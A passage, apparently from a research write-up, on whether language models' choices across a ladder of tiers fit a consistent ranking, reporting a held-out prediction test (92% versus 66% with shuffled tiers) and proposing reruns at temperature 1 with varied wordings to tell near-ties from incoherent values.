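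The models look better on the study's own prediction test. The researchers fitted a formula in which each step up the ladder adds the same amount to the log-odds of choosing the ladder, and each fixed statement has its own level of difficulty. They then used it to predict comparisons they had held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% when they shuffled the tiers. A noisy ranking therefore captures much of the models' behaviour, even though many individual curves dip.

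Repeating the trials at temperature 1, with several wordings of each tier, would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Dips caused by near-ties should shrink towards one half or move elsewhere when the wording changes. A cycle that stayed strong in both orders and under every wording would be much better evidence of incoherent values.
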